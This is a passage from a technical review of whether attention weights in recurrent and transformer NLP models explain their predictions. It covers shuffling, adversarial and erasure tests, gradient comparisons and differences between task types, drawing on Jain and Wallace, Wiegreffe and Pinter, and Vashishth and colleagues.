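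The formula for the logit shows how this can happen. Write c_t for the classifier's response θ·h_t to the vector at position t, so that the logit is Σ_t α_t c_t. Over all possible shuffles the logit averages c̄, the mean response, which is also the logit under uniform attention. Its variance is

Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)² × Σ_t (c_t − c̄)² / (T − 1)

The first sum is large when a few words have most of the weight. The second is small when the classifier responds to every position in much the same way, and shuffling then has little effect however uneven the weights are. The ordinary LSTM tested by Mohankumar and colleagues is close to this case because its encoder vectors lie in a narrow cone, and its output changed little when they shuffled the weights. Their Diversity LSTM was sensitive to shuffling.

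Jain and Wallace found a clear exception in the diabetes data. When the BiLSTM predicted from a discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal. They again attribute this to the few words that strongly indicate diabetes, since the predicted probability drops when the model gives those words too little attention. In terms of the formula, a few positions have a strongly positive response and the others don't, so the second sum is large. A summary for a patient without diabetes has no such positions. The model makes a negative prediction because nothing in the text indicates diabetes, and shuffling the weights doesn't change that.

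### Searching for the most different weights

A shuffle changes the weights blindly. Jain and Wallace also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the output nearly unchanged. For a text with original weights α, they look for k alternatives α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ that maximise

Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + (1 / (k(k − 1))) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The first term rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives, so that the search doesn't return the same heatmap k times. Every alternative must keep the output within ε of the original, again in total variation distance. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification and to 0.05 for question answering, where small differences over many possible answers can add up. In practice they replaced the hard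 limit with a large penalty for exceeding it. They then discarded any alternatives that still exceeded the limit and recorded the largest divergence among the rest.

For many texts this divergence was close to 0.69, the maximum. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Very uneven original weights made the search only slightly harder. The diabetes summaries were again the exception, because the search found only weights similar to the original ones for positive predictions, although it found very different ones for negative predictions.

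The three-word example from the first section shows how easy the search can be. The attention weights there are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the responses are 0.1, 1.5 and −2.0, and the logit is 0.31. Weights of 0, 0.66 and 0.34 give

0.66 × 1.5 − 0.34 × 2.0 = 0.31

The original heatmap highlights word 1. The new one leaves it blank, yet the output is identical.

Longer texts give the search many more sets of attention weights to choose from. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a two-class prediction is a single number, which the model produces from 179 numbers for an average IMDB review. Attention weights over 179 positions can vary in 178 independent ways, and holding the logit fixed removes only one of them.

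The tolerance allows a larger change in the logit when the model is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of −4.6, and one of 0.02 to a logit of −3.9. For the "waste" review, any weights that keep the logit below −3.9 pass the test, including weights that make the prediction even more negative.

So a successful search is weak evidence on its own. It shows that the classifier would reach the same answer from other positions in the text, or combinations of them. The failures on the diabetes summaries are more informative, because those predictions must depend on a few particular positions.

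### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith erased attention weights instead of moving them. They trained 24 classifiers to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics or to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews on scales of five or ten. Half of the classifiers have a single attention layer over all the words. The other half are hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines words into sentence vectors and a final one that combines the sentence vectors into a document vector. For each design, they tried a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes only nearby words, and no encoder. They erased weights only in the final attention layer.

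They first compared the effect of erasing the largest weight in a text with the effect of erasing another weight at random. In the vast majority of texts, erasing the largest weight changed the output more. In most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal, as one would expect if attention measures importance. But the effects were often tiny. Even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, erasing it often changed the output only slightly more than erasing the random one did.

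Few decisions changed either. In the hierarchical recurrent models, erasing the largest weight flipped the predicted class for roughly 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. For 84 to 90 per cent, neither erasure flipped it. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these models typically attend over ten sentences or fewer. They suggest the result is partly due to redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it.

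To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased weights one after another, in ranked order, until the decision changed. A good ranking should put the positions behind the decision at the top, so that few erasures are needed. They compared four rankings:

1. random order;
2. attention weight, largest first;
3. the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
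4. that gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

These gradients differ from the word-level gradients in the previous sections. In the two-class model, the derivative of the logit with respect to α_t is the response c_t, so the gradient ranking does not depend on how much attention a position received. The product ranking uses α_t c_t, the position's contribution to the logit.

Attention did better than random order but often much worse than the two gradient-based rankings. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller set of positions that flipped the decision than attention did for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient ranking found the smaller set outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

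Gradients have one advantage in this comparison, which is that they have a sign. The gradient ranking starts with the positions that most support the predicted class, whereas the attention ranking may start with a position that counts against it. In the three-word example, the gradient ranking starts with word 2, and erasing that word flips the decision, while the attention ranking takes two erasures. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they used a strict definition of importance. Attention might do better if a position counted as important whenever it pushed the output towards any class.

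Attention also does better against the gradient ranking when only the top position is erased. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the largest attention weight flipped more decisions than erasing the weight ranked first by gradient. The effect of an erasure depends on both the size of the weight and how strongly the output responds to it, so a position with a large gradient and almost no attention is a poor one to rank first. The product ranking uses both, and erasing its top position flipped more decisions than erasing the largest attention weight in all 24 models.

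The encoder made a large difference here too. In the recurrent models with a single attention layer, the decision often changed only after Serrano and Smith had erased a very large share of the weights, including many small ones. It changed after far fewer erasures with the convolutional encoder, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. These results fit the idea that a recurrent encoder copies the evidence for a class into many positions, so that no small set of them is indispensable.

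### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted tests that account for how a model learns its attention weights. They used the same BiLSTM and six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive examples that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

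Their simplest test was to train the BiLSTM with uniform attention. They argue that if attention isn't needed for a dataset, nobody should expect it to explain predictions on that dataset.

In the next test, Wiegreffe and Pinter put one model's attention weights into another. They replaced the encoder with a layer that processes each word separately, and trained this simpler model with the attention weights held fixed. If the BiLSTM's weights mark the informative words, they should also help this model, which has no access to context. The table gives F1 scores for both tests. The last column uses weights from an adversarial model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained separately.

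| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, own weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
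| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

Uniform attention lowers the BiLSTM's score by 0.07 on diabetes and barely changes it on the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case. In their view, the small effect of shuffling attention weights on AG News is not evidence against attention as explanation, because the model doesn't need attention for that task. They may be right, but that is also a good reason not to show attention heatmaps for AG News.

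Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the uniform-attention model from scratch, so its encoder and classifier could adapt to the missing attention. Its scores therefore show whether a good classifier for the task needs attention, but not whether a classifier that learned to use attention depends on it.

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On diabetes, it scored 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights and 0.404 with uniform weights. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the label, and that information is useful outside the BiLSTM. But this result is about the words and the task, and doesn't show how the BiLSTM reached its own predictions. The BiLSTM could put its attention on "waste" because the word is informative, and still make the same prediction with its attention on ten other positions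 instead.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight BiLSTMs that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. On SST, the models attended to much the same words, but on the diabetes summaries with negative predictions, the weights varied a lot between models. Jain and Wallace had found very different weights for those same summaries by searching for them, which is less impressive if ordinary retraining produces similar differences.

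### Training a whole model as the adversary

Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text. In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter required a single model to produce different weights on all texts. Starting from an ordinary model b, they trained a new model a to minimise

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

for each training text. The first term is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. A larger λ pushes the new model towards more different attention at the expense of matching the outputs.

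The table shows the results for four values of λ on each of two datasets. The divergence between the attention weights is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over the test texts.

| Dataset | Divergence in attention | Change in output | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| IMDB | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
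| Diabetes | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

On IMDB, a model can attend to almost entirely different positions and still classify reviews as well as before. On SST, the adversary could change the weights even more, reaching a divergence of 0.65 with an F1 of 0.81. On diabetes, F1 falls below that of the uniform-attention model once the weights differ this much, and the output changes fastest for summaries of patients with diabetes. Attention is therefore hardest to change on diabetes, where Jain and Wallace's tests had also found that it matters.

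Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the per-text search exaggerates how easily attention can change, because it produced larger divergences in attention with less change in output than any of their trained models. They concede that most of the curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. Four years later, Jain and Wiegreffe's joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), offered two readings of a curve that rises quickly. The rise suggests that attention resists manipulation and so can be a faithful explanation. But the output changes little throughout, and ordinary retraining also changes attention considerably, which suggests the opposite.

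When Wiegreffe and Pinter used an adversary's weights in the simple model, F1 on IMDB fell to 0.700, well below the 0.863 for uniform weights. They take this as evidence that the adversarial weights are inferior, and that the attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about the words. The anaemia results don't fit this interpretation, since the adversary's weights did as well there as the BiLSTM's.

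The IMDB result can also be read as evidence that an accurate model can have a misleading attention heatmap. The adversary classifies reviews as well as the ordinary BiLSTM, but the simple model's score shows that the words at the positions it attends to are poor guides to the label. The adversary's encoder must therefore bring evidence to those positions from elsewhere in the review. Anyone who read its heatmap as a list of important words would be misled. Ordinary training seems to produce much better heatmaps, but it is not guaranteed to.

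### Is attention a separable part of the model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first argument against the shuffles and the search is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the encoder vectors, and it learned to do so together with the model's other parts. People read heatmaps as explanations because the model learned to attend to the highlighted words, but weights that a researcher sets by hand no longer reflect what the model learned.

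Ju and colleagues (2021) go further, writing that a network with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model" (quoted in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues). Grimsley and colleagues (2020) object on philosophical grounds. In Bastings and Filippova's summary, they argue that a causal explanation requires being able to intervene on a single variable while holding the others fixed, and that nobody can do this with attention in a deep network.

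This last claim seems too strong for a classifier with one attention layer. Jain and Wallace left the encoder vectors and the classifier's parameters unchanged. Only the averaged vector and the output changed, and an intervention is supposed to reveal such effects.

A stronger form of the objection is that the classifier was never trained on such averages and may respond to them strangely. Jain and Wallace note that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. This would be a serious problem if the unusual weights had changed the output, because the change might be an artefact, but it matters less when the output stays the same. If 100 random arrangements of the weights all give nearly the same prediction, the prediction didn't depend on which words had the large weights. The objection applies more strongly to the adversarial search, because an optimiser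 can exploit odd behaviour that random shuffles would rarely trigger.

Jain also replied, as he and Wiegreffe recall in their joint talk. He agreed that the meaningful unit is the attention layer as a whole rather than a single set of weights, but asked why, in that case, papers print heatmaps for a handful of examples.

The trained adversary avoids the objection but tests something different, namely whether another model could have made the same predictions with different attention. Jacovi and Goldberg trace much of the dispute to this difference. By their account, Jain and Wallace assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if it reasons similarly, so one decision should not have two different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way.

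The assumption about two models is doubtful, because two networks can reach the same answers by different routes. Their heatmaps could then differ while each is faithful to its own network. An adversary's success or failure therefore doesn't settle whether the original heatmap was right.

### Must an explanation be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides one possible explanation of a prediction, and that Jain and Wallace are wrong to require it to be the only one. Finding a second heatmap that leads to the same prediction doesn't show that the first is false or meaningless.

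The strength of this argument depends on what an explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, like the reasons people give for their own past actions, one prediction can have many good explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that such explanations should not be required to be unique, and that researchers should ask human readers to judge the heatmaps, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accept the uniqueness requirement if the explanation has to be faithful. They write that if a model can produce the same prediction from very different attention weights, attention analysis does not capture the relationship between its input and output.

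When the evidence is redundant, a prediction can have more than one faithful explanation. Suppose a review contains both "waste" and "awful", and either word alone would make the prediction negative. A heatmap that highlights only "waste" is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace would prefer a model to highlight all the plausible explanations, but they accept that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation. The central question, which Jain raised in a later reply to Wiegreffe and Pinter, is whether attention shows which cause the model used when there may be several valid ones.

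Tests on BiLSTMs suggest that the prediction often doesn't change. Jain and Wallace wrote that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the negative prediction, but their search compared the encoder vectors at those two positions, not the words themselves. The vector at "was" may be enough for a negative prediction because the encoder has copied evidence into it from elsewhere in the review. In that case, both heatmaps correctly identify vectors that would have been sufficient, but neither shows which words the evidence came from.

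This also explains why Jain and Wallace's non-mixing encoder did better in their tests. Each of its vectors represents a single word, so if a vector is enough for the prediction, so is its word. Words can still be redundant with each other, but the encoder adds no further redundancy.

### What the two sides agree on

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted more of the original paper than their title suggests. They found its experiments on how attention correlates with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing. They also confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTM classifiers on some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to researchers who want one true, faithful interpretation from attention. But they rejected the general conclusion that attention cannot explain predictions.

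They argued that researchers should check each model and task separately. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language account of their paper, warns against "a one-size-fits-all stance". In 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe presented it as common ground that attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, which depend on the dataset and the model. Wen and colleagues found one such dependence when they repeated the adversarial training, which produced different weights for classification but not for question answering or inference. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had definitive theoretical support.

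### Redirecting attention in language models

The 2019 experiments changed one attention layer at the end of a classifier. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention in every layer and head of several small language models. They added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax. They expected this to help because such words seem to carry context forward in a sentence.

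At the largest setting, attention to these words rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. GPT-2's and LLaMA-3.2-1B's predictions got neither better nor worse. OPT-1.3B's predictions improved at some distances and worsened at others, with almost no net effect, and two runs of LLaMA-3.2-3B suggested that its predictions may have become somewhat worse. Adding commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions 40 to 80 tokens later. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, and that the amount of attention they receive is largely a by-product.

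The measurements don't quite support such a broad conclusion. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for words five tokens back, but the distances at which they found no improvement were 40 to 90 tokens. They also tested whether extra attention makes predictions better on average. Training has already tuned the weights, so there is little reason to expect that shifting them would help, and the average change can be near zero even when individual predictions change a great deal in opposite directions.

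## Why two-text tasks and translation give different results from classification

Most of the evidence that changing attention weights has little effect on predictions comes from models that classify a single text. Vashishth and colleagues suspected that the result came from this choice of task. They ran similar tests on inference, question answering and translation, and found that replacing or shuffling the attention weights ruined the output. They concluded that attention explains predictions when the model computes it from two sources, such as a question and a story. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, because the design of their two-text models accounts for much of the difference.

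"Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks" sorts tasks into three types. Single-sequence tasks have one input text and are represented by SST, IMDB, Yelp reviews and AG News. Pair-sequence tasks have two input texts and are represented by SNLI, MultiNLI (inference on sentences from several genres), CNN and the three bAbI tasks. Generation tasks produce a text as output and are represented by three English–German translation datasets, including News Commentary and Multi30k, a set of image captions.

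The single-text model is the recurrent classifier with additive attention from the earlier experiments. Vashishth and colleagues also tried a hierarchical version like Serrano and Smith's. The pair model encodes the two texts with separate recurrent networks and uses the last vector of the second text as the query for attention over the first. In a variant that Rocktäschel and colleagues had proposed, the network for the second text starts from the final state of the network for the first. The recurrent translation models use either additive or dot-product scoring. Vashishth and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, for classification and inference, and tested a standard transformer for translation.

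### Is attention over a single text only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues offer a formal reason why single texts should behave differently. A gating unit multiplies a network's input by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same input:

h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication and σ is the sigmoid function. They prove that attention over a single text is such a gate by making three substitutions: f leaves the encoder vectors unchanged, g is the scoring function u·tanh(W_1 h_t + b), and softmax replaces the sigmoid. They argue that this reduction fails for two texts, because the scores also depend on the second text, and for translation, because the scores also depend on the decoder's state. From this they infer that single-text weights "cannot be interpreted as attention" and don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

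The algebra doesn't support that inference. For a given hypothesis, the query Q is a fixed vector, so W_2 Q is too. The pair model's score, u·tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q), is therefore the single-text score with W_2 Q in place of b. By the same three substitutions, attention over a premise is also a gate, whose settings depend on the hypothesis.

Attention weights can still be informative if attention acts as a gate. If the gate let the word "waste" through and blocked the rest of a review, its weights would be an excellent guide to what the classifier received. Whether attention works this way in a trained model has to be tested experimentally.

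### The cost of replacing the learned weights

Vashishth and colleagues changed the weights in three main ways. They trained models with uniform attention from the start, switched trained models to uniform attention, and shuffled the weights of trained models. The table gives the scores for the models with additive attention. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

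| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform from the start | Uniform after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| AG News | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
| CNN | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| bAbI 1 | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
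| bAbI 2 | 95.8 | 48.4 | 35.4 | 27.5 |
| bAbI 3 | 92.8 | 44.4 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Training with uniform attention lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on IMDB and 41.8 points on SNLI, and lowers BLEU by 10.4 points on Multi30k. Vashishth and colleagues report average relative losses of 0.1 per cent for single texts, 49.5 per cent for pairs and 51.2 per cent for translation. The last two figures match their results, but the first does not. Over the four datasets and both single-text designs, the average loss is 0.475 points, or about 0.6 per cent of the original accuracy. Elsewhere, the paper correctly gives this loss as around 0.5 points. The error exaggerates the contrast, but the relative losses for pairs and translation are still about 80 times the loss for single texts.

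The columns also show separately whether a task needs attention, which Wiegreffe and Pinter tested, and whether a trained model depends on it. On IMDB, uniform attention lowers the score by 0.8 points when the model is trained with it and by 6.3 points when it replaces learned weights. Shuffling the weights lowers the hierarchical Yelp model's accuracy by 10.7 points, about a sixth. Some single-text classifiers clearly depend on their attention weights, though Vashishth and colleagues describe the effect on single-text tasks as small, and it is small compared with the effect on SNLI.

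When a model's learned attention weights are replaced after training, its performance probably drops partly because it receives averages unlike any it was trained on. The clearest evidence comes from translation, where a Multi30k model trained with uniform attention scores 20.9, while one whose learned weights are replaced after training scores 1.9.

### How the second text reaches the classifier

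The collapse on SNLI has a simple cause. In the pair model, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise vectors, h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t. A separate network computes the vectors h_t from the premise, so the hypothesis affects the average only through the weights α_t. With uniform attention the average becomes

h_α = (1/T) Σ_t h_t

which does not depend on the hypothesis at all. The model must then decide whether a hypothesis follows from the premise without any information about the hypothesis.

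The accuracies fit this account. SNLI has three balanced labels, so guessing gives about 33 per cent, and the uniform model gets 33.9. The variant by Rocktäschel and colleagues also falls to 33.9, from 78.1. In that variant, information passes from the premise encoder to the hypothesis encoder but not back, so with uniform weights the model has no access to the hypothesis either. In question answering, the uniform model has no access to the question but still has the story. It can guess a place that the story mentions, which may be why the bAbI models still get about half the answers right.

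The SNLI experiment therefore removes an input along with the attention weights. Testing whether inference needs attention requires a model whose classifier receives the second text some other way. The BiLSTM in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* attends to each text separately, without a query, and passes both averages to the classifier, along with their absolute difference and element-by-element product. Uniform attention lowered its accuracy from 80.7 to 80.4 per cent on SNLI, from 66.7 to 65.9 on MultiNLI and from 83.0 to 82.9 on Quora question pairs. These losses are as small as those on film reviews. A recurrent model can evidently do inference without learned attention weights if its classifier can compare the texts itself.

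The same bottleneck may explain why Wen and colleagues could train adversarial models with different attention for classification but not for question answering or inference. If information from the second text reaches the output only through the attention weights, an adversarial model with drastically different weights is likely to lose information needed for the task.

It also affects what a heatmap means. Suppose the premise is "A kid is playing in the garden", and the model correctly labels three hypotheses, one that follows from the premise, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. The premise vectors are identical in all three cases, so they must contain, in different mixtures, what the classifier needs to produce each label, and the scoring function has to pick the right mixture. A large weight on "playing" might mean that the model predicted "contradiction" because "playing"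 conflicts with a word in the hypothesis. It might also mean only that the vector at "playing" happens to push the classifier towards "contradiction", in which case the vector at a comma or an article could have had the same effect. Training rewards the correct label either way. A prediction can therefore depend entirely on the attention weights even when the highlighted words explain it poorly.

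Question answering leaves less room for this, because the vector at the answer word is the obvious place to get the answer. Mohankumar and colleagues found that ordinary LSTMs tend to attend to the answer word, and that erasing a few of the largest weights is enough to change the decision. Even so, if a story says that Sandra went to the garden and the question is where Sandra is, a heatmap that highlights "garden" mostly repeats the answer and doesn't show how the model connected the garden with Sandra.

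Translation is a better test of whether a task needs attention, because with uniform weights the decoder still receives the average of all the source vectors. But it gets the same average for every word it writes, so one vector has to represent the whole sentence, which is roughly the problem that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to avoid. The score falls by a third on the captions and by more than two-thirds on News Commentary because the decoder cannot select different source words at different steps.

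### Shuffling, erasure and human judgement

Vashishth and colleagues also repeated Jain and Wallace's test of shuffling the attention weights. Shuffling changed the output only slightly for single texts, even when one word had more than three-quarters of the attention. It changed the output much more for text pairs and translation.

They then compared erasing the largest weight with erasing a random one, as Serrano and Smith had done. In single-text models, the two erasures had similar effects on the output even when the two weights differed greatly. In pair and translation models, erasing the largest weight changed the output considerably more. For the pair models, both tests have the same complication as uniform attention, because the weights are the classifier's only source of information about the second text. Shuffling leaves the SNLI model at 34.7 per cent, again close to guessing.

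The human evaluation mixed 100 IMDB reviews that had the original attention weights with 100 that had shuffled weights, and did the same for bAbI. Annotators judged whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the model's prediction. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, at most 1) of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI.

| | IMDB, original | IMDB, shuffled | bAbI, original | bAbI, shuffled |
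|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three words relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

The IMDB columns show heatmaps that were plausible but not very faithful. People found the original heatmaps sensible in 84 per cent of cases, yet shuffling made nearly all of them senseless and lowered accuracy by only seven points. On bAbI, the heatmaps looked sensible and the predictions depended on them.

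Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in pair tasks. The annotators could not test this because they saw which words had high weights but not how the model used them. Having sensible words in the top three by weight is also a fairly low standard. Mohankumar and colleagues showed people two heatmaps for each bAbI 1 question, one from an ordinary LSTM and one from their Diversity LSTM, and people preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap in 99 per cent of cases.

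In one IMDB example, "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home ...", the words with the most attention were "great", "too" and "bad". Vashishth and colleagues interpret this as gating, since attention picks out words relevant to either sentiment. But the example suggests another reading, because non-negative weights cannot show which way a word pushed the prediction, whether or not the task involves a second text.

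### Needing attention and agreeing with gradients

Vashishth and colleagues also conclude that attention correlates with measures of "feature importance" when a model needs attention. But the only such measure they used was erasing a single attention weight. They did not compute gradients or delete words, so their result does not show whether attention agrees with gradient saliency on these tasks.

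Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients on several of the same datasets. Agreement was lower on CNN and bAbI 1, where attention matters more and making it uniform roughly halves accuracy, than on IMDB, where doing so lowers accuracy by less than a point. The two harder bAbI tasks make a poor comparison because Jain and Wallace's models answered only 48 and 62 per cent of the questions correctly, while those of Vashishth and colleagues answered 96 and 93 per cent. Jain and Wallace's bAbI 2 model, at 48 per cent, did no better than one with uniform attention and may never have learned to use the question properly.

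Measurements by Mohankumar and colleagues support this. Their ordinary LSTM answered 99 per cent of bAbI 1 questions correctly, and its decisions changed quickly under erasure. Yet the Pearson correlation between attention and integrated gradients was 0.33 on bAbI 1 and 0.45 on CNN, compared with 0.40 to 0.68 on four sentiment datasets.

Attention can also agree with gradient saliency when the model barely needs learned attention. Among the five datasets that Neely and colleagues tested, BiLSTM attention agreed most with integrated gradients on SNLI, but the same BiLSTM loses only 0.3 points on SNLI when its attention is uniform.

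For pair models, part of the mismatch is built into the usual gradient score. As before, c_t is the classifier's response to position t, and z = Σ_t α_t c_t is the logit, here for one label. Differentiating through the softmax gives the effect of a small change in the raw attention score e_t:

∂z/∂e_t = α_t (c_t − z)

A hypothesis word with embedding y_j affects the logit only through these scores, so its gradient is

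∂z/∂y_j = Σ_t α_t (c_t − z) ∂e_t/∂y_j

Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they differentiate, which sets this sum to zero. In a pair model of this design, every hypothesis word would get a gradient score of zero, even though the model can only guess without the hypothesis. These zeros don't appear in their results because Jain and Wallace score only the words that receive attention, which in SNLI are the premise words. The scores of the premise words also leave out whatever those words contribute to the comparison between the texts.

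This omission can't explain all of the disagreement. Leave-one-out reruns the model and recomputes the attention weights, so it includes these effects, but its tau with attention on question answering is just as low.

Bastings and Filippova cite Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), who found that saliency methods aligned source and target words better than attention weights did, even in translation, where the need for attention is clearest.

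### Similar attention maps, different verdicts

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) had already found a case in which attention over two texts revealed little. Their paper, *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, examined ESIM, then the basis of many of the best inference models. ESIM encodes both sentences with a BiLSTM and computes a score e_ij for every pair of premise word i and hypothesis word j. For each word, it uses these scores to average the other sentence's vectors, then compares the word's own vector with that average. It runs a second BiLSTM over the comparisons and classifies the result. Both sentences therefore reach the classifier directly as well as through the attention weights.

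One study paired the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses: that the kid is taking a nap in the garden (contradiction), that she is having fun there with her family (neutral), and that she is having fun there (entailment). A small ESIM classified all three correctly. Its attention maps were nearly the same for each pair, because the model was matching mostly the same words.

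Ghaeini and colleagues then plotted the size of the derivative of the winning label's score with respect to each e_ij. These maps differed clearly between the three examples. For the contradiction, the largest values included the match between "is playing" and "taking a nap". For the neutral case, the match between "kid" and "her family" stood out. For the entailment, the match between "is having fun" and "kid is playing" stood out.

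The same method showed a difference between two ESIM models whose attention maps looked alike. Both models were given the hypothesis "A man ordered a book" with two premises, one in which John ordered a book from Amazon and one in which Mary did. The small model answered "neutral" both times, while the larger one answered "entailment" for John and "contradiction" for Mary. The derivatives for the small model were concentrated on "ordered", and those for the larger model on the match between "man" and the name.

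The formula for ∂z/∂e_t suggests why this derivative is more informative than the weight alone, at least in a classifier with one attention layer. As the first section showed, erasing weight t changes the logit by (α_t / (1 − α_t)) × (z − c_t). The size of the derivative is the size of this change multiplied by 1 − α_t, so the two sizes are almost equal when the weight is small. In the three-word example, the derivatives have sizes 0.126, 0.357 and 0.231. The largest belongs to word 2, the word whose erasure flips the decision, whereas the attention weight is largest for word 1.

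ESIM has further layers after attention, so the formula is only a loose analogy there. Ghaeini and colleagues also chose their examples by hand, judged the maps by eye, and didn't test whether changing the highlighted scores would change the prediction. Still, their examples show that attention can align two texts sensibly without indicating what the model predicted from the alignment. This counts against the general claim that attention reflects a model's reasoning whenever there are two inputs.

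### Task type in transformers

Vashishth and colleagues' results for BERT limit the gate argument further. When they shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers, performance dropped substantially on single texts as well as pairs. They explain that the proposition doesn't apply to self-attention, because each word's weights depend on another word's vector. If so, what matters is whether the query is fixed, not how many texts the model takes as input. The proposition is about recurrent classifiers with a fixed query, and most of the single-text evidence comes from such models.

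In the translation transformer, shuffling attention weights hurt performance most at the start of the decoder and in the attention from the decoder to the encoder. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this to the near-complete loss of information about the source sentence. Shuffling several layers of BERT hurts performance similarly, since it disrupts almost every exchange of information between words. This drop shows that BERT depends on its attention weights as a whole, but not that any particular attention map explains a prediction.

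*A Song of (Dis)agreement* reports results for DistilBERT with uniform attention in every layer. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on IMDB and 1.9 on SST, which are single-text tasks, but by 5.6 on Quora, 10.1 on SNLI and 18.0 on MultiNLI, which are two-text tasks. So the type of task matters in this model, even though neither text is hidden from it. DistilBERT reads both sentences as one sequence, and only attention moves information between positions. With uniform weights, each position receives the same average of the whole input, so attention cannot link a word in one sentence specifically to its counterpart in the other. Some of the loss may arise because DistilBERT was pretrained with ordinary attention, but that affects single-text tasks too and cannot easily explain the gap between the two kinds of task.

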